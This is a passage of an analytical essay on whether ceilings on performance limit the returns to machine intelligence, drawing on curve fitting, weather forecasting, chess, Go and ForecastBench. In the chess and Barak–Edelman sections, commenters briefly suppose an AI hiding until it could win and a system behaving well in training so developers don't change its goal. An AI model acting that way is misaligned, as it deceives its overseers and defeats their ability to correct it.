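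If the amount of chance is unknown, repeated trials can help to measure it. Suppose a laboratory tests many pairs of samples that match in everything a predictor is allowed to see, and the two results differ in 10% of the pairs. If the results within each pair vary independently, the best possible accuracy is between 90% and about 95%:

- It is 90% if a fifth of the samples behave like coin flips and the rest are certain. Half of the coin-flip pairs differ, which makes 10% of all pairs, and a predictor gets half of the coin flips wrong.
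- It is about 95% if every sample has the same 5.3% chance of an unusual result, since 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 is about 0.10.

The laboratory learns this without knowing why the results vary, so the second premise is false as a general rule. But the method needs pairs that match in all the available information, and such pairs are rare when there is a lot of information. For example, two patients of the same age and blood pressure may still have different genes.

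### Reading a ceiling from a curve

Without a proof or matched pairs, people usually estimate the ceiling from the shape of past progress. The table shows two systems whose scores follow logistic curves. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of that at step 5, and the other has a ceiling of 95% and reaches half of that at step 5.46.

| Step | Score with a ceiling of 60% | Score with a ceiling of 95% |
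|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 16% | 18% |
| 5 | 30% | 37% |
| 6 | 44% | 60% |
| 7 | 53% | 78% |
| 8 | 57% | 88% |

After three steps, the scores are almost the same, and a tester would need about 25,000 questions to tell the two curves apart with reasonable confidence. At step 5 a thousand questions would be plenty, but by then the first system is halfway to its ceiling. Even with that many questions, the tester would need to know that the curves are logistic and how steep they are.

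With a ceiling *L* and a midpoint *m*, the score at step *t* is *L* / (1 + *e*^−(*t* − *m*)). Long before the midpoint, this is very nearly *Le*^−*m* × *e*^*t*, so early scores can determine only the product *Le*^−*m*, not *L* itself. The two curves have similar early scores because this product is about 0.404 for both. Any higher ceiling with a correspondingly later midpoint gives the same product, so the early scores fit many different ceilings.

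Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth curve, returns to self-improving AI measured over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because stronger growth at one stage can make up for weak growth at another. He still counts such measurements as limited evidence and suggests also looking at how the returns have been changing.

On a logistic curve, that change is hard to see early. The percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so a system at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. At step 3 in the table, the two systems have slowed by 12% and 8%, and ordinary noise could easily hide the difference.

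In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a language model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They then fitted two formulas to the scores from the first 200 training steps. One formula levels off, while the other rises forever by the same amount for each tenfold increase in computing power. Both fitted closely, and the curves were often nearly indistinguishable, which made it hard to tell from these scores whether performance had a ceiling.

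The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula that has no plateau, while the other model's scores levelled off. The mathematics-only model must have a ceiling too, since its scores are percentages, but the data didn't yet show where it was.

A curve that has already flattened can also make the ceiling seem lower than it is. In the forum discussion, the sceptic's opponent pointed out that someone in the 1920s could have used diminishing returns to argue that atomic bombs were impossible, because even a hundredfold increase in research would have produced only somewhat stronger explosives. That person would have been right about chemical explosives, whose power depends on the energy in chemical bonds, but nuclear fission releases millions of times as much energy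 per kilogram. The example comes from hindsight, however, and a field with flattening returns may have no such discovery ahead of it.

### A limit fitted to reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict where a training run would level off. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor), mostly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted the share of correct answers, *R*, with an S-curve:

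*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

*C* is the computing power used so far, *R*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the limit that the score approaches. *C*ₘ is the computing power needed for half the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and got a limit of 64.5%. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and followed the predicted curve closely. However, their published constants imply that the model had already made about 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, and about 98% at 100,000. This shows that a fitted curve can locate a limit once a run has made most of its gain, which is much easier than finding it at step 3 in the table above.

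The choice of formula also made a large difference. When the researchers fitted a power law to the same half of the run, it gave a limit of 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours changed that to 74%, while the S-curve still gave 64.5%. They prefer the S-curve because the run did level off near 65%. But they searched only for S-curve limits between 45% and 80%, so that fit couldn't have returned 100% even if 100% had been the best fit. The restriction probably didn't produce the result, since 64.5% is well inside that range.

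Changes to the training recipe changed the limit. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. With the finished recipe, letting the model write longer answers raised the limit from 61% to 64.5%, and a larger model had a limit of 71%. Three repeats of the same run gave limits within about 1.5 points of each other, so chance probably doesn't explain these differences. Some recipes that were ahead early had lower limits than recipes that started more slowly.

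However, undoing most of the changes in the finished recipe one at a time barely changed the limit. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that the ceiling for these problems was about 61%, when that was only the limit for that model at that answer length.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can usefully forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. This ceiling came from a theory about how errors grow. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. People often credit it instead to Edward Lorenz, whose "butterfly effect" describes how tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until they ruin a forecast.

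A constant doubling time for errors doesn't set a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. If errors always double in five days, each halving of the starting error adds five days to the forecast. Two weeks is 2.8 doublings, so a two-week limit would apply only to forecasts that start with about a seventh of the error that makes them useless.

The claim that there is a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast rests on assuming that errors grow much faster at small scales than at large ones. Each improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by less than the last, and the total stays finite, like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …. Lorenz's 1969 model worked this way, but it left out important atmospheric processes, a criticism he later accepted.

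Newer estimates are somewhat longer. One study found that cutting today's starting errors by 90% would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Detailed simulations gave 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averages of many forecasts, which cancel some of the random error, have shown skill up to about 23 days.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, using a machine-learning model called GraphCast. They started a forecast from a standard reconstruction of the weather on a past date, compared it with what happened next, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would reduce the error. They then repeated the process over longer and longer periods. For 732 starting times in 2020, these changes cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases that they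 extended to 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

The method uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The result bears on whether chaos alone makes a 30-day forecast impossible, but it doesn't show that a real forecaster could make one.

Even for that question, the evidence is uncertain. GraphCast works on a coarse grid and doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors seen in detailed simulations. Vonich and Hakim suggest that these errors may matter less in the real atmosphere than people thought, but a sceptic could reply that GraphCast lacks the process that causes the limit.

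The changes to the starting conditions may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers used the new starting conditions in a different model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim (2026) later gave more reason for doubt in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. On 36 dates, changing the starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79%. Keeping the starting conditions and adjusting the model to fit each date reduced it by 76%, and adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. A close fit in hindsight therefore can't show that the error came from the starting conditions.

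Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if the changes improved both models' forecasts. The benefit to GraphCast fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. They write that the risk of overfitting, or fitting the quirks of a particular case, "raises uncertainty" about whether their 30-day result points to a longer limit.

Sixty years of research have given good reasons to expect some limit, but researchers don't agree on how many days it is. A ceiling derived from a theory is reliable only to the extent that the theory correctly describes how errors grow.

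### From "unknown" to "high"

If nobody knows where a ceiling is, it may be far above the best current score or just above it. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't resolve this, because the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose the best system scores 70% and the ceiling could be anywhere from 70% to 99.99%. If every percentage point is equally likely, the ceiling has an even chance of being above or below about 85%. If every tenfold reduction in the error rate is equally likely to contain the ceiling, that midpoint is about 99.5%.

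Some people on the forums argue that returns should be roughly constant around human level, because human abilities cover a tiny part of the possible range and any smooth curve looks straight if you zoom in far enough. A short enough piece of the curve does look straight, but it may be almost flat. The argument also assumes that the possible range is very large, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

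Comparisons between systems are better evidence of where a ceiling is. If systems built in very different ways all level off at the same score, they have probably reached a shared ceiling, unless their training data has the same gaps or the test is faulty. If a new system passes the score where older ones stopped, that score wasn't the ceiling. A record of experts placing limits too low would also be evidence that a proposed ceiling is too low, though that evidence would come from their past mistakes and not from ignorance about the present case.

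Not knowing how high a ceiling is can affect what people should do. Someone responsible for safety may prepare for a high ceiling without thinking it likely, just as homeowners insure against fires they don't expect.

### Whether evolution stopped where returns fell

Some sceptics argue from evolution that the returns to intelligence must fall off near the human level. They say humans dominate other animals mainly because of their collective intelligence, so natural selection should have kept making humans cleverer for as long as this helped them survive and reproduce. Instead, it stopped at the present level.

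But natural selection stops increasing intelligence when the next improvement would do more harm than good, even if the benefit hasn't fallen. Suppose each extra unit of intelligence brings a benefit of 10, while the first unit does 3 units of harm, the second 6, the third 9 and the fourth 12. Selection stops after three units, although the fourth would bring the same benefit as the first.

Forum replies list several constraints that could have had this effect. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The brain uses 15–20% of the body's calories, which other organs and the immune system also need. A machine's owners, by contrast, can buy more hardware and electricity. Selection also acts largely on individuals, who may do better by saving calories and relying on cleverer neighbours, even if the group would gain from more intelligence.

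Another reply is that evolution had too little time. If intelligence became much more valuable when people acquired language, 50,000 to 150,000 years ago, selection has had only about 2,000 to 6,000 generations to respond. This reply is weaker, because human ancestors' brains had been growing for millions of years before that. That growth doesn't help the sceptics much either, since it suggests that larger brains remained a net advantage over a wide range of sizes.

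One contributor argued that large differences in IQ within a country show that selection for intelligence is not very strong. The contributor thought it plausible that more than half of these differences come from harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed. If so, people with fewer such mutations could be cleverer than anyone alive today without having larger brains. The contributor cited no measurements.

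Biological constraints limited how intelligent humans could become, so we can't infer a low ceiling from where evolution stopped. Some forum contributors also conclude that diminishing returns must begin far above human level, because machines escape those constraints. That doesn't follow, since the constraints affect how hard it is to increase intelligence, not how much the increase improves performance on a task. A machine doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, which would make it easier to build a more intelligent system but wouldn't help that system predict a fair die.

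## Chess and Go as tests of the argument

Chess and Go suit this question because performance in them certainly has a ceiling. In any game where two players take turns, both see the whole board, nothing depends on chance and play must end, each side has a best result that it can guarantee. Perfect play means never making a move that gives up that result, and it exists in both games even though nobody knows what it looks like.

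### Solved games

Many children learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and after that no opponent can beat them, however intelligent. If both players play perfectly, the game is a draw. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this is also true of draughts (checkers). Once both players play perfectly, more skill would not help either of them against the other.

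Two perfect players can still get different results against opponents who make mistakes. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw if both sides then play perfectly. But four of the eight possible replies to a centre opening lose, compared with seven of the eight replies to a corner opening, so the corner is the better opening against someone who replies at random.

Poker has hidden cards and chance, so perfect play means a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program that comes very close to perfect play in heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that a perfect opponent would win at most about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against it. Someone who folds every hand loses about 750 times as much.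 By this measure Cepheus has almost no room to improve, although a program designed to exploit a bad player's habits could win more from that player.

### Felten's argument from chess ratings

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used the history of chess programs to argue against an intelligence explosion, in a series of posts for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. The best programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power had grown exponentially, by about 60% a year, and algorithms had improved at a similar pace.

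Felten then supposed that designing better machines is like chess. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly. He found this plausible but didn't claim to have proved it.

Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that the two scales make identical predictions. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide. A commenter objected that a ranking of players doesn't determine the distances between them, and Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess. Ord makes the same point about intelligence in general.

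Measuring performance by the odds of winning still doesn't produce an intelligence explosion, however. Felten estimated that the programs gained about 50 points a year. Computing power doubled every 18 months, so each doubling came with about 75 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by only 1.54. If the same relationship held in his model of self-improvement, intelligence would grow faster than the square of time but more slowly than its cube. That is much faster than *T* log *T* but slower than exponential growth. The estimate also overstates the contribution of computing power, because better algorithms produced some of those 75 points.

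Felten expected even the linear growth to end soon, because programs were approaching the rating of a perfect player, which he called the "Rating of God". Suppose a program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and plays 50 moves a game. He estimated roughly that it would play half its games without a mistake. It does as well as a perfect player in those games and at worst loses the others, so it scores at least 25% against perfect play. By the Elo formula, its rating is then at most about 190 points below perfect. Felten took an estimate of about 3,600 for perfect play from Ken Regan's research, put the best programs at 3,400 to 3,500, and predicted that ratings would probably flatten within a few years.

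Chess programs' rating gains have slowed but not stopped. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish, a leading free program. At the list's longest time setting, Stockfish rose from 3,397 in February 2018 to 3,530 in September 2020, or about 51 points a year, and then to 3,665 in January 2026, or about 25 a year. The 2026 rating doesn't refute the estimated ceiling of 3,600, because rating lists set their zero points differently. Later in 2026, the Stockfish project reported that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18.

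### Houdini against itself

Felten's graph combines the effects of faster computers and better programs. Kai Laskos had separated the two in July 2013 by making one program, Houdini 3, play against itself. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos let one copy examine twice as many positions, called nodes, per move as the other. In the first match, one copy examined 4,000 nodes per move and the other 2,000, and each later match doubled both numbers. The early matches had about 5,000 games each and the last four about 1,000 each.

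| Doubling | Nodes per move for the stronger copy | Draws | Elo gain | Elo gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4,000 | 16% | 303 | 416 |
| 6th | 128,000 | 38% | 156 | 287 |
| 9th | 1,024,000 | 51% | 115 | 273 |
| 10th | 2,048,000 | 57% | 93 | 247 |
| 11th | 4,096,000 | 61% | 79 | 223 |
| 12th | 8,192,000 | 64% | 78 | 247 |
| 13th | 16,384,000 | 67% | 68 | 234 |

The fourth column shows clearly diminishing returns to search. The last column, calculated from the ratio of wins to losses, falls much less, so much of the decline in the fourth column comes from draws. The last column has no clear trend from the tenth doubling onwards, and each of the last four matches had fewer than 90 losses, so differences of 20 or 30 points between them could easily be chance. Adam Hair found the same effect of draws with another program, Gaviota, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling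 of uP time*. Between the smallest and largest searches he tried, the gain from a doubling fell from 194 points to 124 with draws counted, but only from 265 to 245 without them.

Leaving out draws changes what the rating measures. An advantage that nearly always ends in a draw is of little use to a player who needs to win a match, so the fourth column is the right one for that player. The last column is better for judging whether the deeper search still finds better moves.

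In the same discussion, H. G. Muller suggested starting games from positions where one side is close to a winning advantage, so that a slightly better player should win more often. The Stockfish project now uses openings of this kind. Stockfish's *Useful data* compares version 17 with version 14 in games with ten seconds or one minute per player, plus a little extra time for each move. The two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

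| Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 | Ten-second games | One-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo lead from balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Elo lead from unbalanced openings | 165 | 164 |
| Pairs won for each pair lost, balanced openings | 31 | 103 |
| Thinking time version 14 needs to draw level | 6 times as much | 16 times as much |

With more thinking time, the newer program's lead shrinks, stays the same or grows, depending on the row. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, because the longest test gave version 14 only eight times as much time as version 17, which was still ahead.

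### Extrapolating to perfect play

Laskos used the shrinking gains to estimate the rating of a perfect player. He fitted the formula *a* / (*bxᶜ* + 1) to the gains, where *x* is the number of doublings, and added up the gains it predicts beyond the level where Houdini 3 was known to be rated about 3,170. The total was 1,707 points, which put perfect play at 4,877. Including the twelfth doubling lowered the estimate to 4,870, and Laskos reported that including the thirteenth lowered it to 4,810.

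The small changes make the estimate look more reliable than it is. The sum is finite only because the fitted value of *c*, about 1.59, is greater than 1. Otherwise the sum would grow without limit, as the harmonic series does, and the same method would give perfect play an infinite rating. Another forum member summed Laskos's simpler rule-of-thumb formula and got 4,540 to 4,590. Laskos replied that the simpler formula fails for very long searches, but nobody had tested his fitted formula on such searches either.

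Most of the sum also comes from doublings far outside the data. From the 138th doubling onwards, the stronger copy would examine more positions on each move than the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ that can legally occur in chess, so a program with enough memory would have solved the game by then. His formula still adds about 490 points for those doublings.

Gains from search can also shrink when a program is far from perfect, so the shrinking gains don't show that Houdini was close to perfect. Contributors to another forum pointed to experiments with the board game Hex, in which the gains from longer searches levelled off even for weak programs. More searching can't fully make up for errors in how a program evaluates positions, and a better program can raise the level at which the gains run out. In a tournament the Stockfish project ran with balanced openings, version 15 finished 661 points ahead of version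 7, while a 20% difference in thinking time was worth only 25 to 43 points, depending on the version.

Laskos later took results from a third program, Komodo, as a sign that gains would vanish and every game would end in a draw at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800. In November 2020, in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, a member pointed out that Stockfish 12 was already rated about 3,700 in fast games and still lost 13 games out of 1,390. In the same thread, Laskos gave up on a general rating for perfect play, which he now thought depended on the openings, the opponents and the treatment of draws. A perfect program that sets traps could keep gaining points from weaker opponents without limit, while one that plays any move that keeps the draw might rate below imperfect programs. The two openings in tic-tac-toe differ in the same way.

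### Go and its handicap stones

Draws are rare in Go because White's compensation points usually include a half point. Players traditionally measure a difference in skill by the number of handicap stones the weaker player places on the board before the game begins.

Before 2016, professional Go players commonly guessed that the best of them would need a handicap of about three stones for an even game against a perfect player. That year AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one without a handicap. One forum contributor says, from personal experience rather than match records, that the best players now need three or four stones for an even game with KataGo, a free program, running on home hardware. If that is roughly right, programs are already at least as far ahead of the best professionals as professionals thought a perfect player would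 be.

Nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play. It certainly falls short, because Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in most of their games by steering it into positions it misjudged. But human amateurs could easily beat that program.

In the forum discussion about how much an AI could learn from existing data, the sceptic used handicap stones to argue that intelligence has diminishing returns. The sceptic had read that KataGo was about nine stones above humans and suggested that the best possible player might be 11 stones above them, so even infinite intelligence would add only two stones. The sceptic concluded that people with enough extra resources could beat an AI of any intelligence, just as a player with enough extra stones could beat any opponent.

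The figure of 11 was a guess, so the example gives no evidence of where the limit lies. The second half of the argument is sounder, because a weak player who starts with enough stones on the board can beat a perfect one.

The sceptic's opponent accepted that Go programs get diminishing returns from extra computing, but asked why they had still passed through the human range so quickly. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, needed only three days of training to overtake the version that had beaten Lee. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from diminishing returns that machines will stay near human level for a long time. But the three days cover only one training run, which followed years of research. At Felten's rate of 50 points a year, chess programs would need 20 years to climb the 1,000 points from a good club player to a world champion. How long machines spend near human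 level depends on how fast the inputs grow as well as on the returns to them.

### How much material offsets skill

Chess players can give handicaps too, by removing some of the stronger side's pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, titotal tried this against Stockfish 14. With an estimated rating of 1,100 against the program's rating of about 3,549, titotal would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning a normal game.

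| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost one game in ten |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | First win after about 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game |

A player with an extra queen could win by avoiding large mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible, which simplified the position and made the advantage proportionally larger. titotal concluded that some shortages of resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome.

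That holds for a large enough handicap, but these games are weak evidence of how large it must be, because Stockfish isn't designed to play from so far behind. It chooses the moves that do best against strong replies, and in a lost position those moves may be easy for a human to answer. Leela Chess Zero, another free program, has versions trained to play with a handicap, which keep the position complicated so that human opponents make mistakes. A commenter on *when do brains beat brawn in chess an experiment*, another copy of the essay, beat Stockfish 16 on the first attempt with an extra rook but lost badly to the Leela version trained to play without its queen.

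Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a stricter test. Strong human players competed for prize money and had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to 12 games at once. In 31 games without one of its rooks, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. It performed as well as a player rated 2,321 would with all the pieces. That rating may be too low, because many of the human players were young and probably better than their own ratings. In every game a human won, the human scored at least 97% on a website's measure of accuracy.

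The project estimates that a fair match at this speed would require a human rated about 2,400 if Leela gives up a rook, and about 2,600 if it gives up a knight. In blitz, a human needs to be nearly an international master (typically rated about 2,400) just to break even with an extra queen. titotal, rated 1,100, won most games against Stockfish with the same advantage. The time limits differed, but the gap is far too large to use the earlier results to measure what material is worth against the best possible opponent.

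Thinking time also mattered. Against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela started without a rook and still won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine. That corresponds to a rating of 2,909, almost 600 points above its result in the slow games. In 2013 Laskos guessed that even a perfect program couldn't overcome a knight handicap against a grandmaster rated 2,800. The guess was wrong for blitz, though it may still be right for slow games.

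Resources are also worth more to players who know how to use them, so even within chess, material has no fixed value in rating points. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international master level, about 600 when that player is rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players often blunder pieces, so an extra one doesn't give them a lasting advantage.

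### From games to open-ended problems

A domain with more possible situations and actions doesn't necessarily offer more room for intelligence. Some forum contributors argue that the real world offers far more room than chess, just as chess offers more than tic-tac-toe, because it has vastly more of both. But in Nim, where players take turns removing counters from heaps, enough large heaps give the game more positions than chess, and a short calculation still gives a perfect move in every winning position. The room for intelligence depends on how much better the best available choice is than the one people already make, and counting the choices doesn't measure that.

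Another contributor argued that intelligence may matter less outside games. People act under great uncertainty, and only plans that leave room for error are practical, so the best plan may be barely better than many similar ones. The contributor thought real-time strategy games such as *StarCraft*, where players act quickly and can't see everything, were a closer comparison. Researchers can also limit a program's actions per minute in these games to separate the benefit of speed from that of better strategy.

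Chess and Go refute the claims that a more intelligent player always wins regardless of resources and that diminishing returns always keep machines near the human level. We can't infer from either game how many soldiers or how much money would offset a given advantage in intelligence elsewhere. The players agree on the handicap before the game starts, and neither can gain pieces by persuading other people to help. titotal acknowledges that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, while people who discovered a hostile AI early might have a far larger advantage than a queen. One commenter replied that such an AI would stay hidden until it could win. Chess provides no evidence about whether it could stay hidden, because both players can see the whole board.

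## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the argument

Machines passed the best human chess players by a wide margin. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to happen in relatively few real-world tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they made two predictions:

- AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think this is particularly true of teams of people, and especially of people with simple automated tools.
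- AI will also not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

They gave the same reason for forecasting and persuasion: chance plays a large part in both, so even a perfect system would make many errors, and they think humans are already close to that limit. They also argue that people lose to machines at chess mainly because people are slow, and that most real-world tasks don't need fast calculation or quick reactions.

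Narayanan and Kapoor specify roughly where the ceiling is, which most versions of the argument from ceilings don't, so evidence can count against their version. But the word "meaningfully" is vague, so it is unclear how large a lead would refute it. They also weren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated forecasts or limited patience when persuading someone.

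### Planning in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They imagine a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. They accept that AI will surpass people at work such as software engineering, where others can judge each product on its own merits, but they doubt that an AI chief executive would have much advantage over a human one.

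Their reason is that forecasts further ahead take more skill and data, and more of the outcome depends on chance. Where many people interact, events often become unpredictable beyond some point. A brilliant planner can then do no better than someone using a rule of thumb, and there is little value in an elaborate strategy like a queen sacrifice that brings an advantage many moves later.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the average scores of Swedish men in different occupations on the army's cognitive test. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They take this to suggest that long-range decisions depend less on cognitive ability.

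As with the study of top earners, though, the average ability of people in a job doesn't show how much ability helps them do it. But in the same figures, average scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, and average pay rises from 675,000 kronor to 1,926,000. We would expect this if ability still helped chief executives.

Forum contributors objected that people may cover only a tiny part of the possible range of planning ability. If so, luck and other qualities could decide which human executives succeed, even though a far better planner would still have a large advantage. One of the essay's two authors replied that they couldn't rule this out but saw no evidence for it.

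A planner can also benefit without seeing far ahead. If two firms start at the same size and one makes slightly better decisions, growing 1% more each month, it will be 3.3 times the size of its rival after ten years, even if neither could predict anything beyond the next month. Barak and Edelman could answer that a firm with a human chief executive would get most of this benefit from its AI engineers and advisers. The disagreement would then be about how much the firm loses by leaving the final decisions to a person.

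How far ahead people can predict events also depends partly on their skill. *Superforecasters* are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Greater skill therefore let humans forecast about five times as far ahead with the same reliability, but a forecaster better than any human might not achieve a similar gain over superforecasters.

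A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay objected instead to its conclusion that AI is unlikely to take over. A system with a long-term goal of its own might behave well during training so that its developers don't change the goal. That danger doesn't depend on superhuman long-range planning, so Barak and Edelman could underestimate the risk of takeover even if they are right about strategy.

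### The best possible Brier score

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gives an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose every event has a true chance of 80%. A forecaster who always says 80% gets an average score of

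0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

If the true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an average score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first part is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The second is uncertainty that no forecast can remove.

| Forecast for every event | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

A perfect score is 0, but the best attainable average here is 0.16. A forecaster who scores 0.17 can therefore improve by only 0.01, though a reader who knows only the score couldn't tell how close it is to the limit.

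Squaring the gap also makes each successive gain smaller. A forecaster whose probabilities are always 20 points off has an average score of 0.20 on these events. Halving the error to 10 points improves the score by 0.03, and halving it again improves it by only 0.0075.

More information can lower the best attainable Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose 60 of 100 events are certain to happen and the other 40 each have a 50% chance. On average 80 events happen, so a forecaster who can't tell the two groups apart should say 80% every time and will average a score of 0.16. One who can tell them apart will average 0.10.

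### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well AI systems predict real events. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a computer generates from sources such as conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction platforms where people bet on events or estimate their probability.

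When the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters were still ahead of every model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ForecastBench could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters.

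The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested whether the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

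Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgement, because many concern unusual events, while dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data. In a preliminary ranking based only on dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

The human forecasts in the comparison are few and old. Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores from the public data in *The Copier Line*, an unreviewed forum post. The human forecasts came from 39 superforecasters who took part once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had known answers. Some AI systems answered more than 3,000 questions, but no system answered any of the humans' questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question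 difficulty.

For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 questions, beating the market price's 0.100 by 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's system beat the market price on its own questions by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040), and the two intervals overlap almost completely.

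Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The forecasters had seen a market price ten days older, which makes a high score harder to interpret. On an index where always saying 50% earns 50 points, the institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price they saw. The superforecasters had the price too, so their scores have the same problem.

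Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complained in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from 2024. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it also reported a concern that repeated testing of many systems will eventually put one ahead by chance. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison gets less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

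Equal accuracy is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better. But it does little to support their reason for it. AI systems could have matched the superforecasters because both are near the ceiling, or because the systems are improving and happen to be passing the human level now. Their prediction also concerned geopolitics, while ForecastBench includes many questions about prices and other statistics.

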